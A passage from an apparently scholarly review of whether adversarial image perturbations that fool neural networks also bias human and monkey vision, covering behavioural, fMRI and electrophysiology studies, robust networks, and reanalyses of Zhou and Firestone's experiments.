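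The results were 51.5 per cent for convolutional networks and 52.5 per cent for self-attention networks, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from 0 to 2 percentage points. The data are therefore compatible with no difference, and also with one larger than the convolutional networks' whole effect of 1.5 points above chance. They don't support the idea that convolutional networks have the advantage. Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that a coarse resemblance to the brain's anatomy cannot be the main reason for the agreement between people and networks, so they favour shared image statistics as the explanation.

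This is a good argument against a flaw specific to convolution, but it barely weakens the feedforward account, because both kinds of network process a picture in a single forward pass. Both also learned from the same photographs, so a flaw that comes from the images would appear in both.

A visual system could learn to respond to a pattern that carries no evidence about what an image shows. Suppose that training teaches a network to detect dogs' ears. The training photographs determine how the detector should respond to the patterns they contain, but not to patterns that no camera has ever recorded. Networks of different designs might respond to those other patterns in the same way, for example because they all tend to learn simple rules. They would then all detect an ear in a certain unnatural pattern, although it has never accompanied a real dog. People have not studied ImageNet, but they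 have seen plenty of dogs' ears, and their vision might respond to such patterns in a similar way.

In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) found evidence that networks make many errors in this gap. They used a controlled visual task with a known boundary between the classes, and approximated training on unlimited data. The networks' ordinary mistakes fell close to the boundary, on images that people would also find difficult, but adversarial errors occurred almost everywhere. When the researchers allowed only perturbed images that the task itself could produce, adversarial errors fell by 90 per cent.

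It is therefore plausible that networks learn a flaw from images, at least in an artificial task. The experiment did not test whether different systems make the same errors outside the range of their training, or whether people do. The retraining experiments of Ilyas and colleagues also limit the idea, because networks that learned from perturbations could then recognise real photographs. An ordinary perturbation must therefore contain at least some real evidence, although that may not be the part that influences people.

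### Why errors in noise imply errors nearby

Another reason to expect adversarial errors in people, unrelated to feedback or wiring, comes from research on classifiers. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) starts from the mistakes that classifiers make on pictures with added random noise.

Think of every possible picture as a point in a space with one dimension for each colour value. A photograph of 32 by 32 pixels is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. Random noise moves it to some other point nearby, and a few of these points lie across a boundary, where the classifier gives a wrong answer. If the boundary is flat, the straight-line distance from the photograph to the nearest error is

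distance = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each colour value, μ is the proportion of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong, and Φ⁻¹ reverses the function Φ used earlier. With colour values on a scale from 0 to 1, noise of σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1 per cent, the nearest error is at a distance of 0.23. The noisy copies themselves lie much further away, at about σ√3,072, or 5.54. Spread evenly, the smaller distance amounts to about one step out of 255 per colour value, compared with about 25 steps for the noise. Nearly all of the random noise lies in directions that make no difference to the answer, whereas an attack takes the shortest route to the boundary.

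The networks that Ford and colleagues tested made errors at roughly the distances predicted for a flat boundary, even though real boundaries are not flat. One network labelled 0.1 per cent of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". For that error rate, the formula predicts an error at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. A theorem also covers boundaries of any shape. If a classifier gets a proportion μ of the noisy copies wrong, at least half of the copies must be no farther from an error than the formula predicts.

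As Veerabadran and colleagues note, the argument would apply to people too, since they also make mistakes. Even rare mistakes would be enough. For an observer who misjudged one noisy copy in a million, the formula gives a distance of 0.48, only about twice that for an error rate of 1 per cent. This assumes that the mistakes depend on the picture. If they come from blinks or slips of the finger, the observer will judge the same picture correctly next time, and the theorem does not apply.

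Veerabadran and colleagues add that people and networks need not be susceptible to the same adversarial examples. Suppose a network and a person each have a flat boundary close to the same photograph. A perturbation that takes the shortest route to the network's boundary also moves the picture towards or away from the person's boundary, by the perturbation's length multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the two shortest routes. The pictures in the paired experiments have 196,608 dimensions. If the routes are unrelated, the cosine in a space of that size is typically around 1/443, and is as likely to be negative as positive, so the perturbation would have almost no effect on the person.

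Ford and colleagues' argument may therefore show that people have nearby errors of their own, but it cannot explain why perturbations computed on networks push people's choices in the predicted direction. That effect requires people and networks to have something in common, which could be a feature, a statistic or a flaw.

### Recordings from people

Brain recordings could support the feedforward account if they showed an early response to the perturbation that later processing overrules. Han, Yoon and colleagues (2019), in *Representation of white- and black-box adversarial examples in deep neural networks*, looked for a difference between what the brain registers and what people report. They scanned 14 people with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow as a sign of brain activity. Participants saw 48 pictures of faces and objects for 300 milliseconds each,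 in four versions: unaltered, with random noise, and perturbed towards "gibbon" by each of two attack methods. They had to notice when two successive pictures were both animate or both inanimate.

Participants' accuracy was 97.5 per cent on the unaltered pictures, 97.7 and 96.6 per cent on the two kinds of attacked picture, and 99.2 per cent on the noisy ones, with no significant difference. The researchers also measured how much the activity in each visual region of the brain differed between every two pictures, and compared this pattern of differences with the attacked network's pattern for unaltered pictures. The two patterns were similar when people viewed attacked pictures, in all six regions for one attack and in three for the other, but not reliably so when they viewed unaltered or noisy pictures. Han and colleagues suggest that the early visual cortex represents adversarial perturbations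 differently and that a mechanism higher in the visual pathway may counter their effect.

The feedforward account would predict this, but the result is puzzling because the brain's and the network's responses should match at least as well for unaltered pictures as for attacked ones. The correlations were small and the fMRI data noisy. Because blood flow changes slowly, the researchers used scans from six seconds after each picture appeared, so they could not separate a first sweep of processing from a later correction. The task could also miss a change in perceived category, since a face pushed towards "gibbon" is still animate. The scans show that the visual cortex is sensitive to the structure of a perturbation, but not that it mistakes the pattern for a gibbon.

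### Face-selective neurons in monkeys

Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*, used electrodes in two macaques to record from neurons that respond selectively to faces. These neurons are in the inferior temporal cortex (IT), the last stage of the pathway that monkeys and people use to recognise objects. A simple classifier could tell from their responses, with about 98 per cent accuracy, whether an unaltered picture showed a human or a monkey face. The researchers then altered human faces to look like monkey faces, monkey faces to look like human ones, and patches of random noise to look like human faces.

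One method attacked an ensemble of 14 networks, as in the human experiments. Others blended the picture with one from the target class, or used a network fitted to the responses of 22 of the monkeys' neurons. The ensemble attack barely affected the neurons or people, even at the highest level tested, a typical change of 28 steps per pixel. When it pushed noise towards a human face, the neurons' responses looked face-like for 0.6 per cent of the pictures, compared with 0.4 per cent for unaltered noise.

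If the first feedforward sweep makes the same mistakes as the networks and feedback then corrects them, the neurons should briefly respond to a perturbed human face as if it were a monkey's. Yuan and colleagues looked for this by analysing successive moments of the response, and found no consistent evidence that the ensemble attack worked better at the start. This is the most direct test of the feedforward account among these recordings, and the result counts against that account. But the test could have missed an early error large enough to shift choices by a few percentage points, because it looked for responses that crossed over to the other category.

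Pictures from the network fitted to neurons did influence people. With no visual mask and ample time to look, people answered "monkey" about 64 per cent of the time when shown human faces altered in this way. This doesn't demonstrate a shared flaw either, because the method was designed to reproduce the neurons' typical response to monkey faces, and adding features of a monkey face is an obvious way to do that.

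Yuan and colleagues also estimated how large a change would make half of the pictures succeed. The table shows their figures converted to the typical change per pixel, in steps out of 255.

| Change of category | Networks, under the ensemble attack | People, under the most effective method |
|---|---|---|
| Human face to monkey face | 1.4 | 27 |
| Monkey face to human face | 2.1 | 23 |
| Random noise to human face | 73 | 8 |

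The last row reverses the usual relationship. People readily see faces in noise, while the attack had great difficulty making the networks do so. The comparison is rough, because the networks had to prefer "human face" to about a thousand other categories, and 8 steps is below the range the researchers tested on people. Still, if the errors came mainly from a flaw that people and networks share, we would expect the same changes to mislead both easily.

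### Sensitive neurons and stable perception

Perturbations made for networks had little effect on neurons in Yuan and colleagues' experiment, but perturbations made for the neurons themselves have a much larger one. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, recorded from 21 sites in a macaque's IT over six days, with each site picking up signals from several neurons. Each night they refitted a network to the recordings and used it to compute new perturbations, which they tested the next day. They limited the total change across the image (the ℓ2 norm, with pixel values from 0 to 1).

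Perturbations with a limit of 1, which is less than one step per colour value if spread evenly, changed the neurons' responses. Fifty people who tried to detect perturbations of this size were right 51 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. At a limit of about 4, which is under three steps per value, a picture from a site's least preferred category could make the site respond as strongly as pictures from its most preferred category. At 10, the perturbed pictures produced an average of 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for pictures from the most preferred category, but they usually did not look like that category.

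The sites were about ten times less sensitive than units in a standard network, but slightly more sensitive than units in robust networks. Guo and colleagues call it an apparent paradox that perception seems stable when its components are easy to disturb. They suggest that either human and monkey recognition is less robust than people assume, or an unknown mechanism corrects the errors in IT or at a later stage of processing.

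Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022), in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, reply that there is no paradox unless a few neurons determine which category a monkey sees. If many neurons contribute, disturbing one may not change the category. Suppose a decision depends on the summed responses of 1,000 independent neurons, each with a standard deviation of 1. An attack that raises one neuron's response by 3 also raises the sum by 3, but the sum has a standard deviation of about 32. That shift is small relative to the sum's normal variation, so the decision needs no correction. Lonnqvist and colleagues assume that the perturbations did not fool the monkey, which Guo and colleagues did not test.

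Newer recordings weaken this reply somewhat, since they show that an attack can change activity at several sites at once. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, recorded from three macaques in six experiments, usually from about ten sites at a time. They chose a target pattern of activity, such as a rise at three particular sites and no change at the rest, and computed image perturbations to produce it. Activity typically moved in the chosen direction by 2.7 times its standard deviation across natural pictures, about two and a half times as far as it moved in unwanted directions. The effect was similar when the monkeys saw a rapid series of views of one scene, imitating natural eye movements.

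The altered pictures looked almost the same as the originals. Gaziv and colleagues propose that many states of IT may correspond to the same percept, in which case much of the disturbance would not affect later stages. They did not test what the monkeys perceived. Ten sites are also a tiny sample of the roughly 10 million neurons in IT, so an attack could control all ten and still leave the overall response largely intact.

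Both teams found that IT is sensitive, but neither found a flaw shared with standard networks. They aimed their perturbations at chosen neural responses instead of categories, and computed them using robust networks fitted to the same animals. They also counted spikes between 70 and 170 milliseconds after each picture appeared, without separating early responses from later ones, so the results cannot show whether feedback corrects anything.

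Recent work with network models is evidence against the idea that the brain shares a flaw with standard networks. McNeal and Ratan Murty fitted 14 standard networks to fMRI responses from four people. The fitted models predicted the responses about equally well, but a perturbation that disrupted one often had little effect on another. The brain cannot share all of these conflicting sensitivities. However, the test used a single-step attack on one model at a time, and people may still share the sensitivities that remain when an attack targets a whole ensemble.

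The other line of research uses neural data to guide the training of networks, which makes them more robust to adversarial attacks, according to *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026). If the brain had the same flaw as standard networks, copying its responses should preserve the flaw. The improvement suggests that the brain lacks at least part of what makes these networks vulnerable, although both could still have a weaker version of the flaw.

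## What perturbations from robust networks add

Much of a perturbation computed on a standard network is specific to that network, so it is a poor place to look for category features. Robust networks produce a different kind of perturbation, which can change what people say they see in a photograph even when they see one picture at a time and can't compare two copies.

### How adversarial training changes a perturbation

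Adversarial training adds a step to ordinary training. Before the network learns from a photograph of a dog, a program perturbs the photograph so that the current version of the network misclassifies it. The network then learns to label the perturbed copy "dog". Patterns that the perturbation can reverse become useless or misleading, so in the worked example with 10,000 weak values, the network would have to rely on the shape of the ears.

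The gradient also changes, because it reflects whatever the network's output depends on. If the output depends on ears and outlines, an attacker has to alter them, which takes a larger change.

Recordings from monkeys suggest that the brain is more sensitive to perturbations from robust networks than to those from standard ones. Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, fitted a standard and a robust version of one network, ResNet-50, to neurons in the face-selective regions of two macaques. Both versions predicted the responses to ordinary photographs about equally well. The researchers then used each version to alter ten photographs in graded steps that should have raised or lowered a neuron's firing. The firing followed the intended steps more closely with the robust version, with a correlation of 0.86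 in the first monkey and 0.71 in the second, compared with 0.47 and 0.31 for the standard version.

The results come from only five recording sites in each animal. The researchers thought the robust version's pictures emphasised the contours of faces, while the standard version's emphasised textures such as hair and fur. Fur is also a category feature, so the standard version may still have found something real despite its weaker control.

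### Nine answers and a fifth of a second

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested whether such perturbations change what people report. They recruited 119 people online and showed them one picture at a time for 200 milliseconds, without a mask. Participants then picked one of nine labels (dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab or insect), with no time limit.

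The researchers computed the perturbations on four versions of ResNet-50, one standard and three robust. They limited the total change to the picture (the ℓ2 norm). With colour values on a scale from 0 to 1, and δ standing for the change to each of the 150,528 values in a picture of 224 by 224 pixels,

total change = √( δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ₁₅₀,₅₂₈² )

The three robust versions were trained to withstand total changes of 1, 3 and 10. Perturbations from the one trained at 3 affected people most. When these perturbations pushed pictures away from their original class with a total change of 30, about 90 per cent of people's answers no longer named that class. When the perturbations pushed pictures towards a target class, people named the target about 60 per cent of the time.

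Participants misnamed unaltered photographs 11.6 per cent of the time, or about 1.5 per cent for each wrong label, whereas someone guessing among the nine labels would name the target 11 per cent of the time. Random noise with the same total change of 30 raised their errors only to 13.4 per cent, well within the margin of error, according to the supplement to the paper's published version, *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*.

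The standard network's perturbations had almost no effect. Gaziv and colleagues also tried blending the picture with a randomly chosen photograph of the target class until the total change reached the same size. At a total change of 30, this did not make people name the target more often either. To compare the methods, the researchers estimated how large a change each one needed before people named the target more than 10 per cent of the time.

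| Source of the change | Total change needed |
|---|---|
| Robust network trained at 3 | 9 |
| Robust network trained at 10 | 11 |
| Blend with a photograph of the target class | 47 |
| Robust network trained at 1 | 196 |
| Standard network | Never reached 10 per cent |

The figures of 47 and 196 are only rough, because they fall outside the range the researchers say they used for this calculation. They still suggest that a little adversarial training is not enough, since the network trained at 1 was a worse guide to the target class than plain blending.

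Perturbations from the better robust networks, with a total change of 20, made people abandon the original class at roughly the same rate for displays of 100 to 800 milliseconds. If feedback in the brain were correcting an early mistake, the rate should have fallen with longer displays. The effect also did not depend on starting from ImageNet photographs. People named the target 55 per cent of the time when the researchers started from miscellaneous pictures from the internet and social media, and 70 per cent when they started from random noise, which has no original class to overcome. However, some of the pictures made from noise were unconvincing.

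People were still less sensitive than the networks. They typically needed a change about twice as large to abandon the original class as often as a second robust network that was trained separately in the same way.

### How large a total change of 30 is

The experiments with standard networks limited the change to each colour value, so comparing them with this one requires a conversion. The total change is largest when every value moves by the full limit ε:

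largest total change = ( ε / 255 ) × √150,528 ≈ 1.52 × ε

At 224 by 224 pixels, an ε of 2 therefore allows a total change of about 3, an ε of 16 allows 24, and an ε of 32 allows 49. The 256-pixel pictures in the paired comparisons have more values, so their totals could be about a seventh larger. A total change of 30 is somewhat larger than anything in the paired comparisons and smaller than the maximum in the 2018 experiment with brief displays.

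In other respects, 30 is a lot. Studies of attacks on networks typically use total changes of 3 or less, as Gaziv and colleagues note on their website. Spread evenly, a total change of 30 moves each colour value by about 20 steps out of 255. An attacker could instead concentrate it, changing nearly a tenth of the picture by 64 steps, a quarter of the full range. That is enough to paint a visible muzzle or beak, whereas a limit of ε = 16 would rule out such a strong local change.

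People can see these perturbations, even though their total size is small compared with the distance between two photographs, which is typically about 130. The pictures are therefore not evidence about imperceptible perturbations. A perturbation from a robust network can look like a frog's eye or a patch of feathers, and people who then answer "frog" or "bird" may be describing what the picture shows.

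### Why a faint photograph of a frog fails

The blending result is a problem for the simplest version of the feature explanation, in which any faint trace of another category shifts people's answers. If a photograph of a dog and one of a frog are 130 apart, a total change of 30 towards the frog gives a blend of 77 per cent dog photograph and 23 per cent frog photograph. The blend contains the frog's skin and outline at nearly a quarter of their normal strength, and people still don't say "frog".

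Most of the difference between two photographs has little to do with the category. Blending a photograph of a frog into one of a dog uses much of the permitted change on the frog's pond, the lighting and the framing. It also leaves the frog where it was in its own photograph, so its eyes may land on the dog's shoulder. A perturbation made with a robust network can leave out the pond and turn the dog's existing eyes into a frog's. It can also weaken the dog's ears, which matters because "frog" has to become a more likely answer than "dog".

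According to a network model, a change also has to suit the particular picture to affect neurons. Before their recordings from macaques in 2025, Gaziv and colleagues used a model of the visual system to test whether one fixed perturbation, added to any photograph, could push IT activity in a chosen direction. The model predicted no net effect. When they designed a new perturbation for each photograph, the predicted shifts were typically between 2.5 and 8 times the activity's normal variation. They tested only image-specific perturbations on the animals, so the failure of the fixed perturbation remains a prediction.

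Efficiency doesn't by itself show that a perturbation adds features, since a pattern that exploited a flaw in vision could also be far more efficient than a faint photograph. The comparison also tested only how people named single pictures. If people instead saw two copies of an omelette picture, one with a very faint cat photograph blended in, they might well pick that copy as the more cat-like. That experiment would show how strong the cat photograph must be to produce a 52 per cent preference, which would be a useful comparison for the perturbations from standard networks.

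### Why a standard network seemed to have no effect

Veerabadran and colleagues found small but reliable biases in human choices with perturbations from standard networks, while Gaziv and colleagues found almost none with larger perturbations from such networks. Perturbation size therefore cannot explain the difference, but the number of networks used or the task could.

Gaziv and colleagues computed each perturbation on a single network, whereas the paired comparisons used an ensemble of six. Combining networks strengthens whatever they share relative to the rest, as the averages over 270 networks showed. Suppose a pattern that all networks and people respond to makes up a tenth of each perturbation's length, and the rest is peculiar to each network. If the attacker averages six such perturbations and scales the result back up to the permitted size, the shared pattern makes up 24 per cent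 of the length, or 30 per cent with ten networks.

The task matters at least as much. Averaged over all limits, people in the paired comparisons made the predicted choice about 56 per cent of the time when the photograph showed something else, a d′ of about 0.21. Suppose someone sees a single picture of a dog, and the evidence for "dog" exceeds the evidence for "cat" by 3 on average, with each varying by a standard deviation of 1. The evidence for "cat" will be stronger in Φ(−3/√2), or 1.7 per cent, of looks. A perturbation that raises the evidence for "cat" by 0.21 increases this to 2.4 per cent. In the test with random noise, the standard errors of people's error rates were close to 3 percentage points, so an experiment of this kind could easily miss a difference of 0.7 points.

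The lack of a visible effect on naming is thus compatible with a slight bias in paired comparisons, and with the standard network using some of the same features as people. *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, a conference abstract, describes a wider evaluation by Prince, Wang and others of network models of visual neurons. Models that failed to steer the neurons tended to change fine detail, to which the neurons responded less. But some of these models could still predict which pictures made by other models would steer the neurons. A network may therefore correctly predict that a change will be effective, even though following its own gradient produces different changes.

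The success of robust networks shows that a change of limited size can carry strong evidence for another category, but it cannot settle what the perturbations from standard networks contain. The small biases in the paired comparisons may come from weaker evidence of the same kind, or from something that adversarial training removes.

### Learning from enhanced pictures

Part of the evidence that robust networks add real features is how the pictures they perturb look. Learning experiments are a more demanding test because they show whether what people learn from perturbed pictures helps them with unaltered ones.

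In *L-WISE*, Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024) used robust networks to push pictures towards their correct class. In one experiment, 62 people saw animal photographs for 17 milliseconds and chose among 16 labels. Their accuracy rose from 75 per cent on unaltered photographs to as much as 84 per cent on perturbed ones, with a total change of 20. Three conventional ways of adjusting contrast, lighting and colour had no significant effect, although they changed the pictures more, by an average total of 26 to 106.

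The researchers then taught beginners to tell apart four species of moth, or four kinds of skin lesion. One group learned from randomly chosen photographs. Another learned from photographs that the network had enhanced, strongly at first (a total change of 8) and then less and less. Everyone took the final test on unaltered photographs, where guessing would get 25 per cent right.

| Training pictures | Moths | Skin lesions |
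|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 47% | 38% |
| Enhanced, with the enhancement fading out | 58% | 45% |
| Enhanced to the same degree, in shuffled order | 53% | 39% |

If the enhancement had consisted of patterns that don't help identify moths, the learners would have come to rely on something missing from the test, and their scores should have been lower. In one species, the network had enlarged the dot in the middle of each wing, a mark that distinguishes that moth. The result resembles the retraining experiments of Ilyas and colleagues, with people in place of the second network.

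Part of the benefit came from the order of the pictures, since shuffling them reduced the gain for moths and nearly abolished it for skin lesions. Talbot and colleagues also note that the perturbations may help by removing distractions. In one photograph of an antelope, the network had blurred or nearly erased some buffalo in the background. A moth photograph already contains the moth's features, so strengthening them is easier than adding a cat's features to a picture of an omelette. The experiment is good evidence that robust networks respond to category features that people can use, but it does not test whether the networks can add such features to an unrelated picture.

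### Shared features, different boundaries

Although people readily follow a robust network's perturbations, Reznik and colleagues found that people and robust networks often disagree about what pictures show. They used 1,008 images that two robust networks confidently classified differently, for example as "lion" and "race car". For each image, ten people chose between those two labels, without a time limit, and said how sure they were.

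Each of the four networks matched people's choices between 48.6 and 51.3 per cent of the time on images built to make it disagree with another network. The other participants' majority answer predicted a person's choice 85.0 to 86.8 per cent of the time. The networks did no better on images that all ten people agreed on, or on trials where people said they were certain.

Since the two networks being compared always disagree, every human answer matches exactly one of them, and the average over the networks has to be about 50 per cent. The informative result is that no network stood out, because one could have matched people well and left the others far below chance. In a simulation where one network's predictions determined the human answers, that network scored between 85.5 and 87.9 per cent.

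Networks that weren't used to make the images give a better estimate of the general gap between robust networks and people. Seventeen other robust networks matched people's choices between 60.7 and 73.2 per cent of the time. On average, one of these networks agreed with one person on 67.3 per cent of the images, while two people agreed with each other on 81.3 per cent. Even this gap is probably larger than it would be for ordinary photographs, because the researchers selected images on which robust networks disagree with each other.

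Both findings can hold because moving a picture towards a category is different from deciding where the category ends. Suppose a person and a network both classify pictures as dogs or cats using an ear score and a coat score, with positive values favouring "dog". The person gives the ear score double weight, and the network gives the coat score double weight. The network's most efficient perturbation towards "dog" raises the coat score by 2 for every 1 it adds to the ear score. This is 80 per cent as effective on the person as the best possible perturbation of the same size. But the person would classify a picture with an ear score of 1 and a coat score of −1 as a dog (2 − 1 = 1), while the network would classify it as a cat (1 − 2 = −1). If the two scores vary independently and follow the same normal distribution around zero, the person and the network will disagree on about a fifth of all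 pictures, and a search for disagreement will find pictures from that fifth.

Gaziv and colleagues pushed pictures well into the target class, where both scores are high and the weighting hardly matters, while Reznik and colleagues looked for pictures where the weighting decides the answer. Adversarial training does little to determine the weighting, because it requires the network's answer to stay the same only within a small distance of each training photograph, and many boundaries between the dogs and the cats meet this requirement. Among the 17 networks, those that resisted attacks better did not agree with people significantly more.

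Differences in adversarial training may also explain some of the contrast between the studies by Reznik and colleagues and by Gaziv and colleagues. Reznik and colleagues used four networks trained to withstand changes of up to ε = 4 in each colour value. Gaziv and colleagues mainly used networks trained to withstand a limited total change, and found that perturbations from networks trained with a limit on each value had a significantly weaker effect on people.

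People and classifiers also disagree on ambiguous pictures, even when nobody has searched for images that divide them. *Probing Human-Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images* (2026) tested both on pictures that ranged from a duck to a rabbit. People switched answers nearer the middle of the range than the classifiers did, and the classifiers leaned more towards "rabbit".

Brain recordings also suggest that robust training makes networks more like each other but not more like the brain. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, used recordings from two macaques that had viewed 3,200 pictures. For each pair of categories, such as cars and planes, they scored how strongly each picture counted as one or the other, based on either a monkey's neurons or a network. The two monkeys' scores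 had a correlation of 0.57, while 43 standard networks averaged 0.29 with the monkeys. Robust networks agreed closely with one another but less with the monkeys than a representative set of standard networks did.

This result and that of Prince and colleagues, whose robust network steered neurons better than the standard one, can both be true, although they seem to conflict. Qian and colleagues measured how a system ranks ordinary pictures, while Prince and colleagues measured how neurons respond when a picture changes. In the example with ears and coats, the network's perturbations work well on the person even though the network and the person rank many pictures differently.

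### Pictures that a network treats as equivalent

Perturbations show which changes to a picture affect a network's response. Researchers can also search for pictures that look different but produce the same response. If people and the network recognise categories in the same way, people should recognise these pictures too.

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, started from random noise and adjusted it until it produced the same response in a network as a particular photograph did. When they matched the responses at a late stage of a standard network, the resulting pictures often looked like noise to people, who recognised them at close to chance, although the network still gave them the same label as the photograph. Changes to the training or design of networks made the pictures easier to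 recognise, but in every network tested they remained much harder to recognise than ordinary photographs. The pictures that people found hard to recognise were also hard for other networks, which suggests that each network is insensitive to its own particular set of differences between images.

Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, searched for pictures that differed as much as possible from a reference picture while keeping a network's response to a category such as "cup" high. They measured the difference in the pixels, or in the network's responses at a middle or late stage. Maximising the difference in the pixels mostly changed brightness and contrast, maximising it at the middle stage changed texture and colour, and maximising it at the late stage changed the viewpoint or the number of objects.

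Twenty-five people saw the resulting pictures for 50 milliseconds each, followed by a mask, and chose among 12 categories. They recognised the robust network's pictures more often than the standard network's. This advantage shrank as the researchers moved the differences from pixels to later stages. The robust network's pictures became harder to recognise, while the standard network's were easiest at the late stage. The robust network apparently tolerates changes in brightness much as people do, but its tolerance for changes in viewpoint is less like theirs.

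These pictures differ from the reference by far more than adversarial training covers. The robust network had been trained to withstand total changes of 3, but in a related test the pictures that differed most in their pixels were on average 271 away from the reference, about twice the typical distance between two photographs. People recognised the robust network's pictures best in this condition, which indicates that adversarial training also affects how a network treats pictures well beyond its training limit. Tausani and colleagues suggest showing networks examples of changes that people do and do not tolerate, which could teach the networks about viewpoint as small perturbations cannot.

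## Seeing a category or guessing from superficial cues

A forced choice records which answer a participant picked, but not how they chose it. Someone who presses "dog" for a perturbed image of a cat may have seen a more dog-like animal. They may have worked out which answer the experimenters wanted. Or they may have relied on a cue such as green grass, which often appears in photographs of dogs but is not part of a dog.

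A person sees a category when the picture itself looks more like that category to them. They infer it when they work out an answer by reasoning about the task, for example from the available labels or from what a machine would probably say. A superficial cue is a property that makes a category more likely without identifying it, because the property belongs to the background or is shared by many other categories.

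People respond to a semantic feature only if they could recognise the property as belonging to the category. For dogs, a faint muzzle on the cat qualifies but the grass does not. A golden-brown colour belongs to bagels, but also to pretzels and many other things, so by itself it is only a cue. Participants can infer an answer from either a semantic feature or a cue, and one who notices the muzzle and reasons that "dog" must be the expected answer has still responded to a semantic feature. A picture could also look more dog-like without any semantic feature, through image statistics that people can't name or a flaw that human vision shares with the model.

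### Guessing the machine's answer

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) told participants about a machine that names pictures and sometimes gives surprising answers, then asked them to guess its answers. The eight online experiments had about 1,800 participants in total and used five sets of images from other researchers' attacks.

Half of the experiments used 48 colourful patterns. An evolutionary algorithm had altered these until AlexNet, an influential early network, gave them labels such as "bagel" or "pinwheel" with high confidence. The other images were eight squares that looked like television static, 100 handwritten digits with altered pixels, 22 photographs with a small patch of noise in one corner, and 106 computer-generated objects with an altered surface, including an orange that a network classified as a power drill.

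When participants chose between the machine's label for a pattern and a random one, they picked the machine's label 74 per cent of the time, and 98 per cent of them picked it more often than chance. They also tended to prefer the machine's top-ranked label to its second-ranked one, choosing "bagel" over "pretzel", for example, for a round golden blob. With all 48 labels on the screen, 88 per cent of participants picked the machine's label more often than chance. The machine's label was among the five most popular answers for 63 per cent of the patterns, compared with 10.4 per cent expected from guessing.

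Zhou and Firestone concluded that human intuition is a reliable guide to how machines classify adversarial images, and that people and networks can use some of the same features. They did not claim that participants had recognised a bagel, and they doubted that people could easily have named the target classes without some idea of the options. They point out that a cloud can look like a dog without looking as if it is one, but a network has to pick a label and cannot express the difference.

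### How often people agreed with the machine

Most of these percentages show how many participants beat chance, not how often they gave the machine's answer. A person guessing among 48 labels matches the machine on one pattern out of 48 on average, so two matches counted as above chance. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) calculated that 45 per cent of blindfolded participants would have passed this test. None of the 335 people who chose among 48 labels matched the machine on even half the patterns.

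Dujmović and colleagues therefore calculated the average agreement from the original data.

| Images and choice | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns: machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Patterns: machine's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Patterns: guess the machine's label from 48 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
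| Patterns: "What is this?", with the same 48 labels | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Static: pick the image that fits a label | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Digits: pick the machine's wrong answer | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Corner patches: machine's label or a random one | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Altered objects: machine's label or a random one | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

The agreement was real but mostly modest, and it varied greatly between images. When people chose from 48 labels, a few patterns accounted for much of the agreement. One, which the network labelled "chainlink fence", looked like a chain-link fence. Agreement was at or below chance for 21 of the 48 patterns. On average, the network's label ranked ninth or tenth in popularity among people's choices. An unrelated label would have ranked about 24th, which suggests that many patterns contained something relevant to the label.

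The results were almost the same whether participants guessed the machine's answer or said what the picture was. Perhaps they made the same kind of judgement in both cases, with no special insight into machines. The blog post *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019* makes this point and also shows that people could have reached their answers in the other experiments in very different ways.

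Some of the corner patches contained what looked like miniature pictures of the target class, so people could see the class directly. In the static experiment, participants could also use elimination. All eight images stayed on the screen while the labels changed, so someone who had matched "robin" to one image could rule that image out for "centipede". Accuracy rose over the eight trials, which Zhou and Firestone attribute to practice. Elimination cannot explain the whole result, however, because people were already right about a quarter of the time at the start, twice the chance rate.

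For the digit images, participants knew the obvious answer was wrong and had to pick another. Many chose "8" however the machine had classified the image. Most digits share strokes with an 8, so "8" may have been a sensible guess for someone who saw no second digit.

The blog post also counts only participants whose individual scores were reliably above chance. This reduces the figure for the test of first and second choices from 91 per cent to 31 per cent. That standard is too strict for measuring how widespread the ability was, because a participant needed 32 matches out of 48 to pass, and someone with the average rate of agreement would be expected to get about 30.

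### When all the answers fit

If people relied on superficial cues, they should do much worse when every answer fits the cue. Dujmović and colleagues tested this with ten of the 48 patterns and four labels for each. One pattern, which the network classified as a volcano, contained a fluorescent orange curve. One group of 100 people chose among "volcano", "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which can all involve such a curve. Another group chose between "volcano" and three random labels. People agreed with the network 49.8 per cent of the time with random labels and 28.5 per cent with competing ones, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The network's confidence had been above 99 per cent with all 1,000 of its labels available.

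A simple model shows how little participants needed to see. Suppose each pattern contains one cue that fits the machine's label and half of the other labels, and that participants choose at random among the labels that fit.

| Labels offered with the machine's | Agreement predicted by the model | Agreement found |
|---|---|---|
| One random label | 75% | 74.2% |
| Three random labels | 47% | 49.8% |
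| Three labels that all fit the cue | 25% | 28.5% |
| The other 47 labels | 4% | 10.1% |

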